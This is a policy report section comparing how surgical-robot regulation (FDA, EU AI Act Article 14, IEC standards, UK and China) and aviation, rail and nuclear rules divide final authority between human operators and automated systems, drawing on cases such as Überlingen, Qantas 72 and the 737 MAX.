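On 18 August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that depend on generative AI, which produces new text, images or other output. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and the comment period closed on 19 October. It is relevant here because the FDA is considering whether to grade devices by how independently they act.

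The paper covers devices in which generative methods are integral to the output or function. That excludes an ordinary da Vinci but would plausibly include a commercial robot built like SRT-H, because its upper layer writes the instructions that the lower layer follows.

Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the two axes of the proposed grading. The first is the device's autonomy, from giving information to acting with full autonomy. The second is the severity of the consequences if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The FDA would treat a device that acts under a clinician's continuous supervision differently from one that acts entirely alone.

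The gallbladder robot's position on the activity axis would change during a single operation. It gives information when it labels a tube, directs an action when it recommends clipping the tube, and acts when it places the clip while the surgeon watches. A mistake at any of these stages has severe consequences, since a wrong label can also lead to a cut duct. A regulator could use the grading to require more evidence for clipping than for labeling, but would still have to decide separately whether the surgeon can stop the robot from placing a clip and whether the robot can refuse to place one.

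Nobody can test every input that a generative device might receive, so the FDA also proposes a two-stage competency assessment, somewhat like the way medicine tests doctors. Benchmarking would check the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and ability to cope with new cases, without involving patients. Clinical confirmation would then show that it performs as intended in real or realistic conditions. The evidence could come from old patient records, clinicians' judgments of the output, a prospective study, or shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside real care without affecting it.

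Shadow deployment would be especially useful for writing a rule on disagreement. A robot could label the ducts in several hundred operations while surgeons worked as usual, and reviewers could later determine who had been right each time the two differed. Few other methods would show how often each was right without exposing patients to the robot's mistakes.

The comparison with doctors does not extend to authority. A hospital that credentials a surgeon allows that person to make decisions in its operating rooms, while FDA clearance allows a manufacturer to sell a device. Passing both stages would justify some trust in a robot, but it would not give the robot the right to overrule the surgeon.

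According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold and rely more on monitoring afterwards. If it did, hospitals would know less about a surgical robot's error rate when they began using it, so the surgeon's ability to stop the robot would matter more, at least in the early years.

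### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union wrote an override into law in its AI Act of 2024. The Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an independent assessor known as a notified body must check the device before sale. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems and places the duties on the provider, which for a surgical robot is normally the manufacturer.

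Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 makes the amount of oversight depend on the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. The provider can build the measures into the machine, specify measures for the user organisation to carry out, or do both. In surgery, the provider could build in a stop pedal and specify that the hospital must keep a trained surgeon at the table.

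Paragraph 4 contains the abilities that matter in a disagreement. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, remain aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. Under point (d), they must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Under point (e), they must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". (Paragraph 5 concerns the identification of people by their faces or other bodily features and has no bearing on surgery.)

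For the gallbladder robot, point (d) covers the surgeon who disputes a label or rejects a proposed clip. Because it applies "in any particular situation", a manufacturer could not easily limit the override to a list of approved emergencies. Point (e) covers the surgeon who wants a moving robot to stop. It also allows for the fact that standing still may not be safe, but the Act does not define the safe state when the jaws are half closed on an artery. The Act also sets no time limit for stopping, so a robot that finished its two-second burst of movement before halting might satisfy the wording and still cut the duct.

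The article is less clear about a robot that has stopped or that blocks the surgeon's movement. The answer depends on whether a refusal counts as an "output". The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. When the gallbladder robot identifies a tube as the common bile duct and keeps its jaws open, its refusal looks like a decision, and if it is one, the surgeon must be able to override it. But Article 14 probably gives the surgeon no right to continue after a halt triggered by a force sensor at a fixed threshold, like ROBODOC's, because engineers chose the threshold and no AI inferred it.

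Under Article 14, the provider must supply the abilities in paragraph 4 "as appropriate and proportionate", and this qualification could decide hard cases. Suppose a manufacturer builds a robot that takes three seconds to seal a bleeding vessel and ignores the stop button until it finishes, because an interruption would make the bleeding worse. This design conflicts with the text of point (e). The manufacturer could answer that the purpose in paragraph 2 is to reduce risk, so an interruption that raises it is not appropriate. No court has ruled on such a case. Because Article 14 supports an argument either way, a drafter who wants the surgeon to prevail even then should say so expressly, and one who wants an exception should define it.

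Article 14 does not specify who must oversee the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital would normally choose the operating surgeon, but the Act doesn't require this, so it doesn't settle who has oversight when several people share an operation.

### Dates, and the overlap with the Medical Device Regulation

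In 2026 the EU postponed these duties. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley (2026). For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than the original, according to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

Even after the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, its transitional rule exempts systems that were already on the market, unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore have an older robot that is exempt from Article 14 and a newer one that must comply with it. A surgeon who uses both could not assume that their stop and override controls meet the same legal standard.

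The amendment also narrows the term "safety component". According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), it now covers AI intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, but not AI meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience. Because the provider determines the intended purpose, a manufacturer might present software that moves the camera, or even software that suggests the next step, as assistance to the surgeon. Such software could still be high-risk if it is a medical device in its own right, but the classification of a feature inside a larger robot will be open to dispute.

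Surgical robots must already comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017. It requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use, take account of users' training and working conditions, and limit the harm if a programmable system develops a single fault. It contains no general right to override a device. Like US law, it leaves medical care to others, in this case the member states.

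The two regulations overlap, and the 2026 amendment allows the EU to limit certain AI Act requirements where the device rules give equal or better protection. Mondaq reports that the European Commission must set out the details by 2 August 2027. If the Commission applied this test to oversight, it would struggle to find an equivalent to point (d) in the device rules, because a duty to reduce errors in use is much weaker than a power to override in any particular situation.

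A separate proposal, which the Commission made in December 2025, could change more. It would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), and move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's product list to which the high-risk duties do not apply directly. If legislators adopted it in that form, Article 14's requirements would apply to surgical robots only as far as the Commission wrote similar ones into the device rules. Anyone relying on Article 14 as the legal basis for a clause should first check the proposal's status.

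### The international standards

Manufacturers often use technical standards to show regulators that a device is safe. The International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 80601-2-77, its standard for robotically-assisted surgical equipment, in 2019. It belongs to a family of standards that cover "basic safety", meaning freedom from unacceptable physical hazards, and "essential performance", meaning clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk.

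A regulator could base an override clause on essential performance by requiring manufacturers to treat stopping on the surgeon's command as part of it. Manufacturers would then have to consider what happens to the stop function when something else in the robot fails. Under that analysis, a stop button that depends on the same computer as the faulty motion software would seem much less adequate. However, the standard covers the equipment and does not allocate decisions between the equipment and the surgeon.

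The other document, IEC TR 60601-4-1 of 2017, deals with autonomy directly. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It divides autonomy into four functions, from generating options to monitoring the result, which helps identify the function a dispute is about. For example, a surgeon who rejects the proposed clip disagrees with the robot's selection, while one who restarts a halted robot disagrees with its monitoring. Like the 0-to-5 scale, though, the report describes what the machine does and does not specify whose decision prevails.

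### The United Kingdom and China

Great Britain regulates surgical robots under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives. They cover product safety, and Britain has no general AI statute with a counterpart to Article 14. After 2028, a manufacturer may put the same stop button on the robots it sells in London and Paris, but British law will not require it to follow the EU's wording.

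China has a rule that comes much closer to settling who has final authority, though it concerns diagnosis. The national health authority's 2017 rules on AI-assisted diagnosis require a qualified doctor, not the software, to make the final diagnosis. Companion rules set conditions for hospitals and surgeons that use surgical robots.

The diagnostic rule applies to a single decision that a doctor can sign. It would suit the dispute over the label on the tube, which is close to a diagnosis and leaves time for a doctor to decide. It would help little once the clip applier was moving, because the surgeon's dispute with the robot may then be over in a second, and the rule would have to work through the controls.

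### What surgeons' organisations have asked for

Surgical societies have no power to make device law, but they can set professional standards, which the FDA cannot do. In a September 2025 white paper on regulating AI, the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) argues that regulators designed the present device classes for products with fixed functions, and that these classes fit poorly with instruments that combine sensors, software and varying levels of autonomy. The criticism is fair of the 510(k) route, because comparing a new device with an older one is least informative when the new one does something the old one could not.

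At a 2026 meeting, the Society of Robotic Surgery asked regulators about safety and liability in cross-border telesurgery, how to validate AI that continues to learn, and which changes a manufacturer should be able to make under a plan agreed in advance (*Regulatory Session*, 2026). The last question matters for overrides because an update that makes a robot more cautious could cause it to block movements it allowed the week before, and the surgeon would discover the change in the middle of an operation. A clause on final authority should therefore cover changes to when the robot stops or rejects a command, and require the manufacturer to tell surgeons about these changes before they next operate.

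### Who prevails under each instrument

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Legal force | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, Section 1006 | Binding on the FDA | The FDA may not interfere with a practitioner's choice to use a legally marketed device | Whether the device must obey the surgeon who uses it |
| FDA special controls | Binding on manufacturers of that type of device | Training and user testing for some robots, including how to stop or override AquaBeam | A general right to override, stopping times, and what happens when the robot refuses |
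| FDA draft guidance, September 2026 | None; a final version would not bind either | Topics for manufacturers to address, including latency, motion control, labelling and training | Autonomous and remote robots, which it excludes |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI, August 2026 | None | Nothing yet; it proposes grading devices by activity and consequences | Who prevails at any grade |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, but for medical devices only from 2 August 2028 | Overseers must be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system safely | Stopping times, non-AI safety stops, who the overseer is, and whether a brief lockout is ever "appropriate" |
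| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding now | Manufacturers must reduce errors in use and limit harm from faults | Any general right to override |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Basic safety and essential performance of the equipment | Whose decision prevails |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Guidance only | A way to describe which functions the machine performs | Whose decision prevails |
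| Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Binding now | Safety requirements for the product | Whose decision prevails |
| China's 2017 rules on AI-assisted diagnosis | Binding on hospitals | A qualified doctor makes the final diagnosis | Disputes while a robot is operating |
| SAGES white paper, 2025 | None | Nothing; it argues that the device classes fit autonomous tools poorly | Whose decision prevails |

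## How aviation divides authority between pilots and machines

Unlike surgical-device law, aviation law names a person with final authority, but it has had to make exceptions. Pilots must now follow a collision-avoidance system's instructions when they conflict with a human controller's, some airliners block commands that would stall them, and one fighter jet automatically takes control from its pilot to avoid hitting the ground. Several of these arrangements changed after fatal crashes, and investigators explained which rules and designs had failed.

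### The pilot in command

Section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in that part of the regulations, but only as far as the emergency requires. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can then ask for a written report.

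The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets worldwide standards, has a similar rule. Under ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024), the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and is responsible for following the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not". The pilot may depart from the rules only when safety makes it "absolutely necessary".

A surgical clause could borrow the phrase about manipulating the controls to make clear that a surgeon who watches a robot place a clip has the same authority as one who places it by hand. The pilot's emergency power is also worth copying, because it comes with a limit and a duty to report. A surgeon could be allowed to override any of the robot's restrictions as far as an emergency requires, and be required to explain the decision if the hospital asked.

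However, an investigator can easily tell when a pilot has left an assigned altitude, because doing so breaks a specific written rule. Surgery has no fixed rules of this kind, and a surgeon who cuts a centimetre further left than usual may be responding to the patient's anatomy. The clause would therefore need to say what counts as a departure, such as leaving the approved plan or crossing a boundary that the robot enforces.

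Neither rule on final authority specifies whether the aircraft's own computers must obey the pilot. A note in the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2023) does let a machine use the emergency power in one situation. If the pilot is incapacitated, an emergency landing system may take over and deviate from the rules, but it is then not overruling anyone who is able to decide.

### How the collision-avoidance system gives an order

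The clearest exception to the pilot's freedom to decide involves TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (ICAO calls this type of equipment ACAS). According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, which reply to radio signals, and recalculates the time until their closest approach every second.

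At high altitude, the collision avoidance system TCAS warns the crew of nearby traffic about 48 seconds before the two aircraft reach their closest approach. If the conflict remains at about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and visual order such as "climb, climb". The two aircraft's systems coordinate so that one orders a climb and the other a descent. The pilot then has five seconds to disconnect the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre by hand.

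TCAS therefore selects the maneuver, and the pilot flies it. In the terms used for surgical robots, the system would have considerable autonomy in choosing an action but none in executing it.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich responsible for both was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The main telephone system was also off, and a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger tried to call him but could not get through.

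The table follows the times in the BFU report.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins an order to descend | No new order |
| 36 | The pilot starts down as TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain complies |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend, and the crew acknowledges it | Descending |
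| 22 | Descending | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | Descending | The crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not take in the message |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb, but the aircraft keeps descending | Descending |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed that they had conflicting instructions. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard them.

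The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The TCAS orders would also have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

TCAS could reverse its orders during an encounter if a crew flew the wrong way, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Both aircraft were descending at almost the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so TCAS did not reverse its orders.

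A partial override could cause the same problem in surgery. Suppose the surgeon takes over one instrument and pulls the gallbladder aside while the robot keeps closing a clip with another. Each movement might be safe alone, but together they could pull the wrong duct into the clip. An override clause should therefore specify whether taking over one instrument also stops the others.

### Ranking the machine above the controller

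Before the crash, pilots had several rules to choose from. ICAO's operating procedures let them use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's flight manual said the most important protections against collision were keeping a visual lookout and obeying controllers, but another passage prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS order. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow its orders.

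The right answer already existed in less prominent training guidance from 1997, reproduced by ICAO (2002), under which pilots who received conflicting instructions were to follow TCAS. A near-collision over Japan in January 2001 had also shown the danger. According to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), a controller's instruction conflicted with a TCAS order there too, a crew flew the wrong way, and people on board were injured.

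In 2003, ICAO amended its main operating procedures to rank the conflicting instructions a pilot might receive. The amended text, *Operation of ACAS Equipment* (2003), requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory from the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) even if a controller tells them to do something else. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take priority over TCAS. Pilots may decline to follow an advisory if obeying would endanger the aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the one it gives.

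A surgical rule could make the same distinction between declining a machine's proposal and doing the opposite. The surgeon could always refuse a clip the robot proposes, but commanding a movement the robot has blocked as dangerous could require an extra step, such as a second confirmation.

The ranking also changes what the controller must do. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, once a pilot reports a TCAS order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller resumes responsibility only after acknowledging the crew's report that it is resuming, or has resumed, its clearance. A surgical handover could use the same report and acknowledgement, so that the surgeon and the robot's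 supervisor both know who has control.

ICAO's 2003 procedures still preserve the pilot's general authority, in wording ("best judgement and full authority") close to what the BFU criticised in its report on the crash. The investigators accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but observed that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later found that the ambiguity had practical effects, and warned that some crews might read their manuals as permission to disregard TCAS because of what they could see outside.

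A drafter who gives the surgeon "final authority" in one clause and lists exceptions in another should therefore say which clause prevails. The exceptions should also be in the document surgeons use, because a correct ranking in a training annex did not help the Tupolev's crew.

### Why a ranking is not enough

Even with a clear rule, pilots often fail to follow TCAS correctly. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, describes a study of radar data covering nine million flight hours. By the study's main measure, pilots followed 38% of the orders, and in 58% of cases they did not comply or flew in the opposite direction. According to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, the analysis covered 1,176 orders that each lasted more than eight seconds, long enough for the pilot to respond.

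Many of these pilots responded, but too weakly. About half did not reach the required vertical speed after an order to climb or descend, FlightGlobal reported, and up to 22% moved in the wrong direction. Results were better for some types of order when the researchers looked only at those lasting 12 seconds or more. The study could not directly measure how much danger the failures caused, but it shows that regulators cannot assume people will do what a rule requires within a few seconds.

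Airbus has responded by automating the manoeuvre. One function lets the autopilot follow the TCAS order, and another reduces unnecessary orders, according to Airbus. The company fitted the A380 and A350 with automatic avoidance partly because it feared pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly, 50SkyShades reports. The airline association IATA planned to add measures of compliance to its safety dashboard in 2025 so airlines could monitor their crews' responses.

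The argument for letting TCAS prevail depends on features that surgery mostly lacks. TCAS measures altitude and distance, and can give two crews opposite instructions at once. It also has a standard escape, because moving up or down will usually separate two aircraft. A surgical robot has no second robot to coordinate with, and moving up or down is not generally safe inside an abdomen. If the robot had priority and misidentified a duct, the surgeon would have to act on its mistake. TCAS is a better analogy for cases where the robot detects a narrow, measurable danger, such as an instrument about to exceed a force limit.

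### Airbus's firm limits and Boeing's yielding ones

TCAS usually leaves the pilot in manual control, whereas flight envelope protection lets the aircraft's computers limit what the pilot can make the aircraft do. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and forces within which the aircraft can fly safely. One important limit is the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

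On Airbus airliners since the A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's sidestick sends a request to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers keep the aircraft from exceeding a set angle of attack, banking beyond about 67 degrees or pulling more than about 2.5 times the normal force of gravity, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

Boeing chose limits that resist the pilot's command without blocking it. On the 777, for instance, the control wheel pushes back when the aircraft banks beyond about 35 degrees. A pilot who wants a steeper turn can push harder and get it. The extra force is a warning that the aircraft is near a limit, and it makes crossing the limit by accident less likely.

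Supporters of firm limits argue that such limits let a frightened pilot act quickly. If a mountain appears ahead, the pilot can pull back as far as possible without judging how close the wing is to stalling. US accident investigators saw a similar benefit in the 2009 ditching of a US Airways A320 in the Hudson River, where the software's protection let the captain pull fully back just before touchdown without risking a stall. However, another part of the same software reduced the nose-up response in the final seconds.

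The argument for letting pilots override limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew recovered at around 5 g. The aircraft was seriously damaged but landed safely. A firm limit of 2.5 g might have made the recovery impossible. But a computer that limited the bank angle might have prevented the dive.

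Flight computers can also stop enforcing firm limits, and a pilot who has learned that the aircraft will not stall needs to know at once when that is no longer true. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without full stall protection. The pilot flying raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

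Surgeons already work with a firmer boundary on Mako and one they can switch off on CORI. A third option, closer to Boeing's approach, would let the surgeon push through a boundary with deliberate extra force. That could work for bone, but in soft tissue the surgeon might mistake the robot's resistance for the tissue's.

An Airbus limit comes from extensive testing of one aircraft type, whose wing stalls in much the same way on every flight. Anatomy varies from patient to patient, and a boundary around a bile duct moves whenever the surgeon pulls on the gallbladder. A drafter could therefore allow firm limits on properties of the robot itself, such as its maximum speed, but require limits the surgeon can override where the boundary depends on how the robot interprets the anatomy. The robot should alert the surgeon when either kind of limit stops working.

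### Qantas 72: a protection without a real danger

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false readings to other systems, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB. Two minutes later, the flight control computers reacted to false angle-of-attack values by pushing the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

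The other two data units were working properly. The ATSB explained in an interim report that the computers had failed to filter out some of the false values. Their software normally ignored a sudden spike by keeping the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but a second spike just as that period ended could get through. The computers then treated level flight as a dangerously high angle of attack.

The captain pulled back on the sidestick, at first without effect. FlightGlobal reported that the command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. A second, less severe pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. The crew declared an emergency and landed at the nearest suitable airport.

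This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, according to the ATSB findings quoted by Australian Aviation. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, but the investigators never established what had made the data unit fail. The low rate is a good argument for keeping the protection, which may prevent many more accidents than it causes. But testing would probably not have revealed such a rare fault, so the pilot's ability to recover still mattered.

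If a surgical robot finished a two-second burst of movement before obeying an override, the surgeon would be unable to stop that movement, much as the Qantas captain was initially unable to stop the first pitch-down.

### The 737 MAX: an override that became too hard to use

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system called MCAS adjusted the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The original version relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If that sensor read falsely high, MCAS could push the nose down, stop when the pilot corrected it, and start again five seconds after the correction.

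Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. It assumed in its safety analysis that a crew would recognise the unwanted movement within seconds and respond with an existing procedure. Pilots could counter each movement with electric switches on the control wheel. They could also cut power to the stabiliser's motor and then turn a wheel by hand. Pulling back on the control column, which interrupted automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

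On 28 October 2018, a false sensor reading activated MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system, on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. At the suggestion of an extra pilot in the cockpit, the crew eventually cut power to the motor MCAS was using to push the nose down, and they reached their destination. The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

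In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same fault and did cut the power. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual wheel extremely hard to turn. The pilots restored power, apparently to use the electric switches, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The crew knew of an override and used it, but the fault had helped create conditions in which it no longer worked well enough.

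Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. Before the FAA allowed flights to resume in November 2020, it required Boeing to make MCAS compare the readings from both sensors and switch off if they differed by more than a set amount. MCAS can now activate only once for each high reading, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling the column. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator. A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew.

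These requirements translate fairly directly into clauses for surgical robots:

- A robot may not block or replace a surgeon's command on the evidence of a single sensor.
- After an override, the robot may not repeat the action until the surgeon allows it.
- The surgeon must be able to counter the robot's strongest movement with the controls at hand.
- The manufacturer must disclose every function that can move an instrument without a command, and surgeons must practise stopping it.

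The first requirement would be the hardest to meet. An airliner can carry two sensors measuring the same thing from opposite sides of the nose. In keyhole surgery, the robot and the surgeon may depend on one camera, and blood on its lens can mislead both. A second algorithm analysing the same image would not be an independent source. A dye X-ray would be independent, but it shows the duct at only one moment, and the duct may move afterwards.

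### Taking control at the last moment

The US Air Force has gone further than civil aviation in letting a machine take over. Its F-16 fighters have an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014, that can take control without the pilot handing it over.

The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It intervenes only about a second and a half before the pilot would run out of room to escape. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control once the path is clear. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre from the stick.

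The delay is deliberate. Engineers from the Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, followed by "do not impede" and then "avoid collisions". Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would switch the system off if it interfered with ordinary manoeuvres. It waits until a competent pilot would almost certainly have acted, so it intervenes mainly when the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted.

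In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor radioed him to recover. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive as the student was regaining consciousness. By the early 2020s, the system had saved at least ten F-16s and their pilots, according to public counts. These cases are persuasive because the aircraft would very likely have crashed otherwise, but the count leaves out any harm from unnecessary interventions.

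A clause based on Auto GCAS would let a surgical robot intervene only when serious harm was imminent and the surgeon had not reacted. The robot would have to use the shortest effective intervention, let the surgeon cancel it, and return control afterwards. However, an F-16 has a standard escape manoeuvre, whereas a surgical robot's safe state depends on what the instrument is doing.

The timing would also have to change. An instrument moving at 20 mm per second travels 30 mm in the F-16's time margin of a second and a half. The cystic duct is often only 20 to 40 mm long, so a robot with that margin would interrupt the surgeon throughout the dissection. A much shorter margin would cause fewer interruptions, but the robot would need to know the duct's position to within a few millimetres. The F-16 has a terrain map as a stable reference, but a surgical robot would not, because the surgeon changes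 the anatomy with every cut.

### EASA's levels for people and AI

EASA has begun to define how people and AI should share work in aviation. Guidance it published in 2024 uses three main levels, each divided in two. The scheme specifies how much authority the human user has, which the 0-to-5 scale for surgical robots does not.

| EASA level | What the AI does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
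| 1A, human augmentation | Helps to collect and analyse information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Helps the user choose a decision or action | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides and acts as the user directs | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with the user stepping in after an alert | Limited |
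| 3B, unsupervised automation | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

EASA calls Levels 2A and 2B human-AI teaming. At Level 2A, cooperation, the AI works towards the user's goal under a division of tasks fixed in advance. At Level 2B, collaboration, the user and the AI share an understanding of the situation and can change the division of tasks as they go.

The gallbladder robot would change level during one operation, as it would on the FDA's proposed scale. It would be at Level 1A when it labels the duct and at Level 2A when it places a clip on the surgeon's instruction. If it selected each step itself, as SRT-H did, it would reach Level 2B, where the user no longer has full authority.

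A surgical guideline could copy the third column but fill it in differently from EASA. Supervised autonomy does not require the surgeon's authority to become partial. A regulator could let a robot choose and perform each step and still give the surgeon full authority to stop it, provided the controls worked quickly enough. Stating authority separately for each function would also avoid the problem of experts disagreeing about a robot's overall level of autonomy.

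Level 3A would be a poor basis for surgery at present, because the user depends on the machine to raise an alert, and nothing would trigger one if the robot mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct with high confidence.

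## How rail, nuclear power, cars, ships and medical implants divide it

An F-16 pilot can cancel the aircraft's automatic pull-up from the stick. A train driver usually has to wait for the train to stop after automatic protection applies the brakes, and a person with an implanted defibrillator normally cannot prevent a shock. Several of these fields distinguish between overriding one action and disabling the whole system, and often give those powers to different people. A rule for surgical robots needs the same distinction, because a surgeon who rejects one blocked movement may still want the robot's other protections to work.

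### Rail: the driver cannot simply release the brakes

Automatic train protection brakes a train if the driver exceeds a limit. In the European Train Control System, an onboard computer continuously calculates how fast the train can go and still stop in time, and warns the driver before braking. Britain's simpler Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) checks the train only at certain places, such as a red signal or the approach to one. When TPWS intervenes, the brakes stay on for about a minute, and the driver must speak to the signaller, who controls traffic on the line, before moving off.

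This machine-initiated transfer is easy to defend because a stopped train is nearly always safer than one running past a red signal, and an unnecessary stop only delays the train by a few minutes. The same argument applies to a robot that halts while milling bone, but not to one that halts while an artery is open.

Train drivers sometimes have a good reason to pass a red signal, such as a fault in the signal. Once the signaller authorises it, the driver presses a button that suppresses the automatic stop for about 20 seconds on a passenger train. The protection then resumes automatically. A surgical robot could similarly lift a disputed boundary for a few seconds while keeping its force limits and other boundaries on.

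Isolating the equipment is much more drastic, since it disconnects the protection from the brakes until someone restores it. British rules allow isolation only when the equipment is faulty. The driver must involve the signaller, and the train then runs under restrictions.

Two events show the danger of isolating a train's safety equipment. In September 1997 a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Staff had isolated the high-speed train's faulty warning system, and a more capable protection system on board was switched off. In March 2015 the driver of a steam-hauled train near Wootton Bassett failed to acknowledge a warning in time, so the brakes came on. The crew should have stopped and called the signaller, but they isolated the equipment and kept going. The train later passed a red signal and stopped across a junction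 that another train had just used, but nobody was hurt.

The signaller is a useful check because they can see where the other trains are and are under less pressure to keep this one moving. Few operating rooms have anyone in a similar position, and a surgeon facing heavy bleeding cannot wait for a phone call. A guideline could therefore let the surgeon alone override a single block but require a second person's agreement before anyone disables a protection for the rest of the operation.

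### Nuclear power: a person or the machine can shut the reactor down

A reactor's protection system inserts control rods when a measurement such as pressure passes a set limit. This is called a reactor trip, and it stops the chain reaction within seconds. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the engineering standard IEEE 603 requires control rooms to have manual controls for the protective actions that start automatically. Either the operator or the automatic system can therefore start these actions without waiting for the other.

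Older guidance, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, adds that no single failure in the manual equipment, the automatic equipment or the parts they share should prevent a protective action from starting. Manual initiation should also depend on as little equipment as possible.

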